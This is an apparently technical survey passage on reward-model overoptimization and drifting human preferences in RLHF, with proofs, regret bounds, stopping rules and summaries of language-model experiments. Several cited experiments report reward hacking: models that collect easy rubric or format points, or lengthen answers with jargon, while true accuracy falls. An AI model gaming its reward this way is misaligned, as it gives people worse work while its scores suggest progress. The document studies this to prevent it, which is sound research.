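The loss can come arbitrarily close to $2D$. In the earlier near-tie example, the reward for short answers fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 and the reward for long ones rose to 0.7. Suppose the reference policy gives long answers almost always. It then earns nearly 0.7 under the current reward, and optimizing the outdated reward with infinite strength reduces this to 0.3.

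Only the middle step of the proof involves the training method, and it requires only that the average old reward doesn't fall. The cap therefore also covers imperfect training that raises the estimated reward. It covers best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, because a larger $N$ never lowers the average score.

The proof also implies a test developers can use: if further training raises the average old reward by more than $2D$, it must also raise the true reward. In the three-action example, going from the reference policy to infinite optimization strength raises the old reward by 0.37. This is less than $2D = 0.6$ but more than the span of 0.3, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.07. It rises by 0.17, so even the strongest optimization is better than none in this example.

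The per-step caps add up over time in the same way as the losses from acting on an old reward. If a policy has a constant lag $L$, stronger optimization can add at most $2LV_T$ to its total loss after the first $L$ steps. If the policy is never replaced, the added loss can grow in proportion to time. The caps also require a single $D$ that bounds the reward error for every action, so they don't cover errors with no such bound.

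### Counting the penalty as part of the objective

Theoretical work on KL-regularized learning usually scores a policy by its reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r_{\text{new}}(a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This treats closeness to the reference policy as valuable in itself. One practical reason to do so, according to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), is that training on human feedback often weakens abilities that a model acquired earlier, and the penalty limits this damage.

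Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under this score, which shifts the reference by the current reward in the same way as $\pi_\eta$ shifts it by the old one. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$r_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\eta) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\eta \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

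*SkillShift-Bench* proves that the loss from using an outdated reward equals the divergence between the outdated policy and the ideal policy for the current reward, divided by the optimization strength.

To bound it, note that $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_\eta(a)\,e^{\eta d(a)}$. Let $\bar d$ be the average of $d$ under $\pi_\eta$, keep $\pi_\eta$ fixed, and define

$$G(s) = \log \sum_a \pi_\eta(a)\, e^{s(d(a)-\bar d)}.$$

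The divergence equals $G(\eta)$. Both $G$ and its first derivative are zero at $s=0$. Its second derivative is the variance of $d$ under a shifted policy, which is at most $D^2$, so integrating twice gives $G(\eta) \le \eta^2D^2/2$. In addition, $d(a)-\bar d$ is never more than $2D$, so $G(\eta) \le 2D\eta$. Dividing by $\eta$,

$$\text{loss in penalized reward} \le \min\left\{\frac{\eta D^2}{2},\ 2D\right\}.$$

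The first bound is smaller than the second up to a strength of $4/D$. With a strength of 5 and a drift of 0.1, the first is 0.025 and the second is 0.2. Halving a small drift cuts the first bound to a quarter, because the ideal policy moves only slightly and the score is nearly flat around its maximum.

A policy can earn more true reward than another and still have a lower penalized score. On day 300 of the running example, at a strength of 5, the policy trained on day-0 rewards gives short answers 88% of the time, while a policy trained on current rewards would give them 69% of the time. Short answers are still better, so the outdated policy earns 0.03 more true reward. But its penalized score is 0.02 lower because it has moved farther from the reference than the current rewards justify. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, likewise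 warn that a learner with very low penalized regret may not have the lowest possible ordinary regret.

In tasks with several steps, the quadratic bound grows quickly. Suppose episodes have $H$ steps and only the rewards drift. With $m$ steps left, the best penalized value of the remaining steps can have changed by $mD$, so the loss from the choice at that point is at most $\eta m^2D^2/2$. Adding up all the steps gives

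$$\frac{\eta D^2 H(H+1)(2H+1)}{12}.$$

For ten steps, this is 385 times the bound for a single step. The linear bound grows only to $2HD$, so it is smaller once the strength exceeds about $0.1/D$.

### Even drift and a jump with the same budget

Because the bound squares the drift, the timing of a change matters even if the total stays the same. For the assistant that acts on rewards 100 days old with a strength of 5, the lag drift is 0.04 on most days in the even version of the running example. In the jump version, it is 0.4 for 100 days and otherwise zero. The daily drifts add up to about 38 in the even version and 40 in the jump version, but their squares add up to 1.5 and 16. The bounds on the total penalized loss are therefore about 4 and 40, and the exact losses are about 3 and 30.

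When drift is even, a greedy policy with the same lag loses plain reward only in the 100 days after the best answer style changes. The penalized loss is spread over almost the whole period, because the ideal mixture of short and long answers shifts a little every day.

This advantage of gradual drift depends on the strength. At a strength of 100, the bound for even drift has risen to about 75, while the bound for the jump stays at 80 because the linear bound caps it.

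### Learners that estimate rewards from noisy feedback

Squared errors also explain why a learner with a KL penalty can have low regret when the rewards are fixed. Zhao and colleagues' learner adds a bonus to make its reward estimates optimistic, then samples actions from the reference policy shifted toward actions with higher estimates. Its penalized loss at each step is at most $\eta$ times the expected squared error. After $n$ observations of an action, the squared error is on the order of $1/n$, so the losses add up like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ and grow as $\log T$. In an ordinary bandit, the loss depends on the error itself rather than its square, and the regret grows as $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, the regret after a million steps is about 14 with the penalty and 1,000 without it.

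Their proof requires estimates that aren't too low, and an old reward doesn't meet this condition because some rewards may have risen. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a squared-error bound without this condition. If every error is at most $D$, the bound becomes $\eta D^2$, twice the direct bound above.

Wang and colleagues' learner also follows its current estimates without a bonus. This works because the penalty keeps every action's probability at or above $e^{-\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy, so the learner continues to try all of them. The regret bound contains a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, which is about 7 at a strength of 1 and 22,000 at a strength of 5, so a learner with a bonus has the better guarantee at high strengths.

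Ji and colleagues determined the lowest achievable penalized regret in a bandit with $K$ actions and fixed rewards. When the optimization strength $\eta$ is at most about $\sqrt{T/K}$, this regret is on the order of $\eta K\log T$, apart from logarithmic factors. Above that strength, it is about $\sqrt{KT}$, as if there were no penalty. In their proof, mistaking one reward function for another that differs by $\Delta$ adds regret on the order of $\eta\Delta^2$ per step at low strength and $\Delta$ at high strength, apart from the dependence on the number of actions. The bound for an old reward switches from squared to plain differences in the same way.

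They also simulated four actions over a million steps, with strengths of 5, 20, 100 and 500 and with no penalty. For each setting, they took the highest regret across many reward gaps. This regret grew as $\sqrt T$ without a penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, most of all at the lowest strengths.

Logarithmic regret depends on errors shrinking as data accumulate, which drift prevents. If the lag drift stays at $D$, the squared-error bound increases by $\eta D^2/2$ at every step, so it grows linearly with time.

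*SkillShift-Bench* gives a guarantee for this case. It compares the learner in each episode with the policy that has the highest penalized reward in that episode, and adds up the differences. The learner combines a sliding window and optimistic estimates with the KL penalty. If it knows the combined budget $V$ in advance, its penalized dynamic regret over $T$ episodes is on the order of

$$T^{2/3}(V+1)^{1/3},$$

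leaving out logarithms and the size of the task. These are essentially the same powers as without a penalty, and the strength $\eta$ doesn't appear. The proof counts drift in proportion to its size, so it doesn't use the advantage of squaring.

A rough calculation for bandits suggests that squaring could improve this rate. With a window of $w$ steps, the squared error from noise is on the order of $K/w$ per step. The drift within a window is at most $V_T$ at any step and adds up to at most $wV_T$, so its squares add up to at most $wV_T^2$. For a fixed strength, the total is on the order of

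$$\frac{KT}{w} + wV_T^2,$$

and the best window makes this $V_T\sqrt{KT}$. With a fixed budget, that grows as $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{2/3}$, although the constant increases steeply with the strength.

### Choosing the strength when rewards drift

Developers who care only about reward also have to count what weak optimization forgoes. Let $C$ be the KL divergence of the current best policy from the reference policy. If there is a single best action, $C$ is the logarithm of one over its reference probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for 1%. The best policy's penalized score is its reward minus $C/\eta$, and $\pi^*$ scores at least as high. The outdated policy's score is at most $\eta D^2/2$ below that of $\pi^*$, and its plain reward is at least its score. Its loss in plain reward is therefore at most

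$$\frac{\eta D^2}{2} + \frac{C}{\eta}.$$

The first term is the cost of following the old reward and the second is the cost of staying close to the reference. The sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$\eta = \frac{\sqrt{2C}}{D}, \qquad \text{loss} \le D\sqrt{2C}.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds a similar tradeoff when a softened form of best-of-$N$ sampling uses an inaccurate reward model. A finite optimization strength also gives the best balance there.

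The greedy policy's bound is $2D$, so restraint improves the guarantee only if $C$ is less than 2. The reference policy must therefore already give the current best action a probability of more than $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. A reference policy that gives every action the same probability meets this condition only if there are at most seven actions.

Any particular reply from a language model has a tiny probability, but many replies may be equally good. The best policy can then choose among them in the same proportions as the reference does, and $C$ depends on their combined probability. Restraint therefore improves the guarantee if the reference often gives one of the best replies, but the guarantee is better for the greedy policy if training has to find rare replies.

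For two equally likely answers, the optimized bound is about $1.18D$. In the near-tie example with a drift of 0.2, the best strength is 5.9 if the reference policy gives both answers equally often. At that strength, the policy still gives each answer about half the time and loses 0.2, while the greedy policy loses 0.4. On day 300 of the running example, however, the greedy policy loses nothing, while the policy with the formula's strength of 9.8 loses 0.003.

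The developer has to guess the drift, but a wrong guess has a limited effect. If the guess is $k$ times too high or too low, the bound grows by a factor of

$$\frac12\left(k + \frac1k\right).$$

A guess that is off by a factor of two makes the bound 25% larger. With two equally likely answers, it stays below $2D$ if the guess is off by no more than a factor of about three.

A developer who keeps one strength for $T$ steps can add up the bounds for all of them. With the best strength, the total is

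$$\sqrt{2CT\sum_t D_t^2},$$

where $D_t$ is the lag drift at step $t$. The table applies this to the 1,000 days of the running example, with a reference policy that gives both answer styles equally often.

| Policy and history | Best strength | Guarantee at that strength | Guarantee, greedy | Actual loss, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen on day 0, even change | 5.1 | 272 | 400 | 100 |
| Frozen on day 0, single jump | 4.2 | 333 | 400 | 200 |
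| 100-day lag, even change | 30 | 45 | 76 | 4 |
| 100-day lag, single jump | 9.3 | 149 | 80 | 40 |

Restraint improves the guarantee in every row but the last, where the lag is 100 days and the reward jumps once. There, the estimate is correct on 900 of the 1,000 days, and on those days restraint only makes the policy give the worse answer more often. Lowering the optimization strength only during the 100 days after the jump would avoid most of this loss. *Tracking Drift* (2026) derives a schedule for the weight on randomness from a similar balance.

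In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) recommends a heavier KL penalty as the more cautious choice when objectives may shift. He considers replies judged on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, whose relative weights may differ between training and use. He proves that if optimization is strong enough, the trained model gets less reward on average than a system that picks the best reply after learning the current weights.

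This theorem alone doesn't justify the heavier penalty, because such a system would also outperform a weakly optimized model. In the three-action example, lowering the optimization strength from 4.5 to 1 would reduce the true reward from 0.77 to 0.67, even though the objective has changed. A heavier penalty is easier to justify when the remaining differences in old reward are small compared with the drift and the reference policy already does well.

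Gans also suggests keeping a general model and selecting among its replies at the time of use. The selection can follow new preferences without retraining, but it needs an up-to-date way of scoring replies, and generating several candidates for each answer takes more computing time.

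## Stopping rules and experiments on over-optimized rewards

A developer can limit optimization by stopping training early instead of using a heavier KL penalty. The best time to stop is just before the true reward starts to fall, but during training the developer usually sees only the estimated reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a safe stopping point from a limit on how wrong the estimate can be. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

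### Policies as points and rewards as directions

In a Markov decision process, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less because of the discount factor. This gives one number $x_\pi(s,a)$ for each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, so a policy is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are pairs. Its value is

$$\sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

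The points that some policy can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner belongs to a policy that never mixes actions. Because the value is a weighted sum of the coordinates, every reward corresponds to the direction in this space in which the value rises fastest. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if their directions are the same, and the angle between the directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Before measuring the angle, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the reward that contributes the same value under every policy, such as a constant added to the reward for every action.

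Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the estimated reward fastest. At first it moves in a straight line. If the angle between the estimated and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and has to turn to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For a bandit with three actions, the polytope is a triangle. In the earlier example of chatty, plain and useless answers, the old rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0, and the current ones are 0.7, 0.9 and 0. The path starts in the middle of the triangle and runs straight until the policy stops giving useless answers. The policy then gives 53% chatty and 47% plain answers, and the true reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.79. From there, the path turns to follow the edge toward the chatty corner, where the true reward is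 0.70. Training with a KL penalty takes a curved path, so its true reward rises and falls more smoothly.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in estimated reward per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. Each time the path turns, its new direction is less aligned with the estimated reward, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

### How often the true reward falls

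To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues simulated grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, walks along a cliff edge, tree-shaped tasks, and tasks with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each task they drew two random rewards and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make the estimated rewards, then optimized each estimate with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

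If people's tastes moved in a straight line from one random reward to the other, every outdated estimate would be one of these mixtures, and older estimates would lie farther from the current reward. But real tastes rarely change from one random reward to an unrelated one, so the 19.3% is weak evidence of how often drift in human preferences would cause a fall. Falls were less likely when the angle between the rewards was small, as it would be for a recent estimate.

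*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among a model's replies, such as best-of-$N$ sampling. When these methods use an inaccurate reward, the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

### A stopping rule for an outdated reward

Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the estimated and true rewards. Let $g$ be the gain in estimated reward per unit of distance that the policy moves in the polytope. Training should stop as soon as

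$$g < \sin(\theta)\,\|r_{\text{old}}\|,$$

where $\|r_{\text{old}}\|$ is the length of the estimated reward vector. The pseudocode printed in the paper appears to reverse this inequality, since it continues only while the gain is at or below the threshold. The theorem and its proof support stopping when the gain falls below it.

For an outdated reward, it is simpler to state the rule in terms of how far the reward vector has moved. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the length of the change between the old and current reward vectors. When the policy moves a distance $m$, the old reward rises by $gm$. The change in rewards can reduce this gain by at most $\delta m$, because the effect of a vector on a movement is never more than the product of their lengths. Therefore

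$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge (g-\delta)\,m.$$

The true reward is sure to rise as long as the old reward gains more than $\delta$ per unit of distance. This condition agrees with the published rule, because the shortest change that turns a vector by an angle $\theta$ (up to 90 degrees) is $\sin\theta$ times as long as the vector.

As the estimate ages, $\delta$ can grow, so training has to stop earlier. Suppose the reward for chatty answers in the three-action example falls by 0.001 a day while the others stay constant. The old reward rises by 0.78 per unit of distance toward the edge of the triangle and by 0.07 per unit along the edge. Because $\delta$ grows by about 0.0008 a day, the rule permits full optimization for the first 86 days, then stops training at the edge. The rule is slightly too cautious here, since chatty answers remain best until day 100.

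The even version of the running example has only two actions, so the polytope is a line segment and the path never turns. The rule correctly permits full optimization until day 500 and none afterwards.

With many actions, the rule can become far too strict. If the rewards of $K$ actions each change by up to $D$, then $\delta$ can be as large as $D\sqrt K$, or $100D$ for 10,000 possible replies. For bandits, measuring how much probability the policy moves, rather than the distance it moves, avoids this problem. If training shifts a share $m$ of the probability from some actions to others, the change in rewards can reduce the gain by at most $m$ times its span. The true reward is therefore sure to rise as long as the old reward gains more than the span per unit of probability moved. In the three-action example, this version allows full optimization until day 100, when chatty answers stop being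 the best.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up a lot of that reward. The table shows the loss for one of their two training methods, and the other gave similar results.

| Task | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
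| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The losses are large because the rule stops training as soon as any reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The losses were smaller when the angle was small, so the rule suits recent estimates better than old ones. If the true angle is larger than the limit $\theta$, the reward can fall as far as it would without the rule.

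### Errors that are small only on average

The $2D$ cap on the loss from stronger optimization requires the error to be at most $D$ for every action. Developers can more easily measure the average error on replies that the reference policy tends to give. Rare replies barely affect that average, but optimization can make a rare reply common if its estimated reward is too high.

Suppose every reply is worth 0.9 except one worthless reply, which the reference policy gives 0.1% of the time. The estimated reward is correct for every other reply but is 1 for the worthless one. The average error under the reference policy is only 0.001, but a policy that always picks the reply with the highest estimated reward gives the worthless one every time and loses 0.9.

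Gans gives an example with three replies in which moderate optimization helps. The estimated reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favor.

| Reply | Share under reference | True quality | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, better replies tend to have higher estimated rewards, because C is rare and A scores above B. Gans shows that true quality falls from 0.743 under the reference policy to 0.4 with unlimited optimization. The formula for the KL-penalized policy gives the values in between.

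| Strength | Share of C | Estimated reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Up to a strength of about 30, training mostly replaces B with A. Beyond that, it mostly replaces A with C, and above about 120 the policy is worse than the untrained one. The fully optimized policy loses 0.5 compared with always giving A, which is more than twice the average absolute error under the reference policy (0.20) but less than twice the largest error (0.28).

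A KL penalty makes a weaker cap possible. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy trained with strength $\eta$ gives no reply more than $e^\eta$ times as often as the reference policy does. An average absolute error of $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy can therefore grow to at most $e^\eta\varepsilon$ under the trained one. The argument behind the $2D$ cap then gives

$$\text{loss relative to the reference policy} \le (1+e^\eta)\,\varepsilon.$$

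With an average error of 0.001, the bound is about 0.15 at a strength of 5. At a strength of 10 it is 22, which guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1.

Measuring drift has the same problem. A developer could ask people to re-rate a sample of the model's usual replies and compare the new ratings with the old ones, but the comparison would only estimate the average drift over common replies. People's opinions of replies in an unusual style may have changed much more, and the next round of training could make that style common.

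### Errors without an upper limit

Reward models for language models can output any real number, so their largest error may be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may give no protection if the errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million replies. A policy that gives such replies 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average estimated reward by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.01. If those replies are ordinary in quality, the true reward barely changes, because 99.9% of replies are as before. A policy that uses rarer and more extreme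 errors can get the same gain in estimated reward with even less divergence.

A bell-shaped distribution of errors doesn't allow this, because extreme values are so improbable that making them common requires an enormous divergence. For such light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization can raise the true reward without limit as the penalty is relaxed. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of the true reward and that the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to violate the independence assumption.

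To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

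A different penalty can help if the errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a reply's probability more heavily. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, any fixed limit on this divergence also limits the rise in estimated reward.

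When rewards lie between 0 and 1, drift alone can't produce heavy-tailed errors, because no reward can change by more than 1. Such errors arise when an unbounded reward model also has errors of its own, and drift adds to them.

### Over-optimization in language models

Most experiments on language models follow a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments throughout training would be expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. The experimenters train a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, optimize a policy against it, and score the policy's replies with the gold model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their best-known figure, which plots the scores from both reward models against the policy's KL divergence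 from its starting point. The gap between the curves shows how far the policy exploits quirks of the smaller model. Karwowski and colleagues summarize the results as a gold score that rises and then falls, with a milder fall for larger reward models and more training data.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the fall to the evaluator's training data. Strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of replies that were rare in that data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of such replies.

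The same pattern appears with other kinds of rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics, which list criteria that a good answer should meet, and tested the models on questions from a different source. In the medical experiment, the test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600. By the end, the rubric score had risen to 72% while the test score had dropped to about 28%. On science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

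*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and answering correctly. Total reward and accuracy rose together at first but diverged from step 1,302 onward, because the model had learned to collect the easier points without giving correct answers. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help, because the problem was how the reward added up the points.

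The true reward can also fall almost from the start. In an experiment on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy on 84 test questions early in training:

| Step | Estimated reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

After all 476 steps, the model's answers to 141 of 320 other test questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 had changed from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

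The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. If this were the divergence over whole answers, a standard inequality would limit the expected change in accuracy since step 15 to about 8 points, half of the change measured in the test. The logged value is therefore probably an average per token (a word or part of a word). Per-token divergence adds up over a long answer, so behavior can change a lot even when the logged value is small.

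In all of these experiments, finding the peak required separate test questions, gold scores or human judgments. If the reward is outdated, those checks would also have to reflect people's current preferences, since an old test set may contain the same outdated judgments as the reward model.

### Reward models that no longer fit the policy

A reward model can become outdated even if people's preferences stay the same, because training the policy moves its replies away from those the reward model was trained on. A change in preferences can make the scores wrong even for replies similar to the reward model's training data.

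One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this. In each round, they used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to compare replies to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on those comparisons, and trained a policy with 410 million parameters against that reward model for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

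Over-optimization decreased with each round, though a little remained after the fourth. For most versions, the gains shrank after the third round. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results.

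That last finding depends on the gold model staying the same, because all the comparisons then reflect the same preferences and more data can only help. If preferences changed between rounds, the developer, like a bandit learner, would have to choose between keeping old comparisons to reduce noise and dropping them to reduce error from drift.

New comparisons are expensive, so other researchers have tried to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during training but give more weight to comparisons between replies that the current policy is likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote replies $a$ and $b$, and $\pi_i$ is the current one, the weight is

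$$\frac{\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}.$$

They also change the KL penalty so that it keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of its original one.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of forum posts, using a gold model to judge how often a policy's summary beat a reference summary. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the win rate averaged 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% with two rounds of reward-model retraining. In a separate comparison based on single runs, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty raised the win rate to 67.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without retraining the reward model. The reweighting was also mild because they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. A pair of replies that had become a thousand times more likely therefore counted less than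 1% more.

The weights correct for a change in the policy but not for a change in people's preferences. The full formula has the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels only because Ackermann and colleagues assume it stays the same. If it has changed, the old choices remain wrong however they are weighted.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model after every training step. Their method, R2M, lets the reward model read the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy uses internally to represent a text. To save computing time, R2M adjusts only the part of the reward model that reads these states and the layer that outputs the score. It treats the replies that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt as the winner and loser of a comparison,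 so it uses no new human judgments.

With R2M, the share of replies that an automated judge preferred on a standard chatbot test rose from 26.0% to 31.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 30.2% to 38.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On forum summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set of recorded preferences rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

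R2M learns from its own rankings, so it can't detect changes in people's preferences. If users grew tired of long answers, a reward model that favored length would keep choosing long answers as winners, and each update could strengthen the outdated preference.

None of these three studies changed the preferences the policy was supposed to satisfy. They show that updating a reward model can help when the policy has changed, but they don't measure the loss from lag drift. To measure it with the same design, an experimenter could switch to a different gold model after training the reward model, then optimize policies to different degrees and score them with the new gold model. Only Wolf and colleagues' method could respond to such a switch, because the other two don't collect new judgments.

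## How often to update a policy and how long to train it

The reward keeps changing during a training run. Each extra training step brings the policy closer to the best one for the old reward, but it also makes that reward more outdated.

Suppose a run uses the rewards of the day it starts. After $G$ days, the policy's average old reward is still $c\,e^{-kG}$ below the best possible, where $c$ is the initial shortfall and $k$ the speed of training. If no reward moves by more than $v$ a day, the lag drift at release is at most $vG$. By the same argument as for the $2D$ bound,

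$$\text{loss on the day of release} \le c\,e^{-kG} + 2vG.$$

This bound is smallest at

$$G = \frac1k \ln\frac{ck}{2v}.$$

In the even version of the running example, $v$ is 0.0004 and a reference policy that gives both answer styles equally often starts 0.2 below the best. If training halves this shortfall every two days, the best training length is about 13 days, or about six if drift is ten times as fast. The best length depends on drift only logarithmically, so errors in the guessed drift change it little. It also doesn't depend on how long the policy is in service, because each later day adds $2v$ to the bound however long training took.

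How often to start a new run depends on what a run costs. Replacing the policy every $M$ steps contributes about $2MV_T$ to the bound on dynamic regret. If each replacement costs as much as $u$ units of reward, the total is about

$$\frac{uT}{M} + 2MV_T, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad M = \sqrt{\frac{uT}{2V_T}}.$$

With a budget of 0.4 over 1,000 days and a cost of 2 per update, the best interval is 50 days.

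### The case for pausing updates

Lee and colleagues argue that pausing policy updates can help even if the updates use no resources. They study an agent that acts while it learns, so the environment changes during every update. The setting comes from *Tempo Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by several of the same researchers. In that paper, the agent decides when and for how long to interact with its environment.

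At the start of each interval, the agent forecasts the value each action will have at the interval's end. It updates its policy toward that forecast once a second for $G$ seconds, always acting on the newest version, and then holds the policy fixed for $N$ seconds. In one example, it updates for 10 seconds, holds for 3, updates for 4, holds for 8 and updates for 5.

The bound on the agent's dynamic regret in each interval has three parts:

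- **Optimization.** If a share $q$ of the optimization error remains after each update, this part is
$$C_1\left(\frac{1-q^G}{1-q} + Nq^G\right),$$
where $C_1$ depends on the error at the start.
- **Forecasting.** This part is $(G+N)(C_2\delta + C_3)$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the forecast, $C_2$ is a constant, and $C_3$ comes from a bonus for randomness in the training method.
- **Drift.** This part adds up, for each second, the change since the current phase began.

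For an interval of fixed length, the forecasting part doesn't depend on how the agent divides its time between updating and holding. If the environment never changes, the drift part is zero. Moving a second from holding to updating never increases the optimization part, so holding has no benefit in that case.

Lee and colleagues prove that when the reward drifts, holding the policy fixed for some length of time lowers the part of the regret due to drift. In their six-step example, where the reward changes abruptly, the drift count is 1 if the agent updates its policy for four steps and holds it for two, and 3 if it updates for all six.

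The reduction occurs because the bound's count of drift resets to zero when the agent switches from updating to holding. If rewards move by $v$ a second over a 30-second interval, the count is $435v$ for an agent that updates throughout and $210v$ for one that switches halfway. But the count is also $435v$ for an agent that never updates, so under this bound, constant updating and no updating are equally good responses to drift.

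Bounding the loss differently removes the advantage of pausing. The forecast is for the end of the interval, so every second can be compared with that point. The loss at any second is then at most the sum of the optimization error, the forecasting error, and the effect of changes between that second and the end. This last term does not depend on when the agent stops updating, so the bound is lowest when the agent never pauses. Lee and colleagues' proof instead uses the forecast's error around the time of the switch, while their theorem uses its error at the end of the interval.

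The result therefore shows that pausing lowers one upper bound on regret, not that it lowers regret itself. If the forecast is wrong, pausing could still help in the way early stopping does, by preventing further updates that would move the policy toward the wrong target.

### Experiments with pauses

Lee and colleagues tested pausing on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots. The robots earned more reward the closer they came to a target speed, which followed a sine wave over the episodes. Their method adds forecasts and pauses to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value estimate. During a pause, it updates the value estimate but not the policy.

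The experiments varied the share of iterations with policy updates from 10% to 100%, in forecast cycles of 5 or 20 iterations for HalfCheetah and 5 or 15 for Swimmer. The forecasting method earned a higher average reward than SAC in most cases, and updating at every iteration wasn't always best. The paper reports the average rewards only in plots. The error bars show half a standard deviation across 36 combinations of training settings, so they describe sensitivity to those settings rather than variation between repeated runs.

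The shortest cycle gives a rough check on the noise. With five iterations per cycle, shares of 20% and 30% round to the same update schedule, as do 40% and 50%, so any difference in reward within either pair must be due to chance.

A third experiment tested forecasting without pauses. An agent had to cross a grid of 12 by 3 cells while avoiding cells that sent it back to the start, and the goal moved to another corner after 10,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each cell, didn't find the best new route in the remaining steps. The forecasting version found it shortly after step 15,000. Past values couldn't reveal the coming move, so the forecasts must have helped the agent react to it rather than anticipate it.

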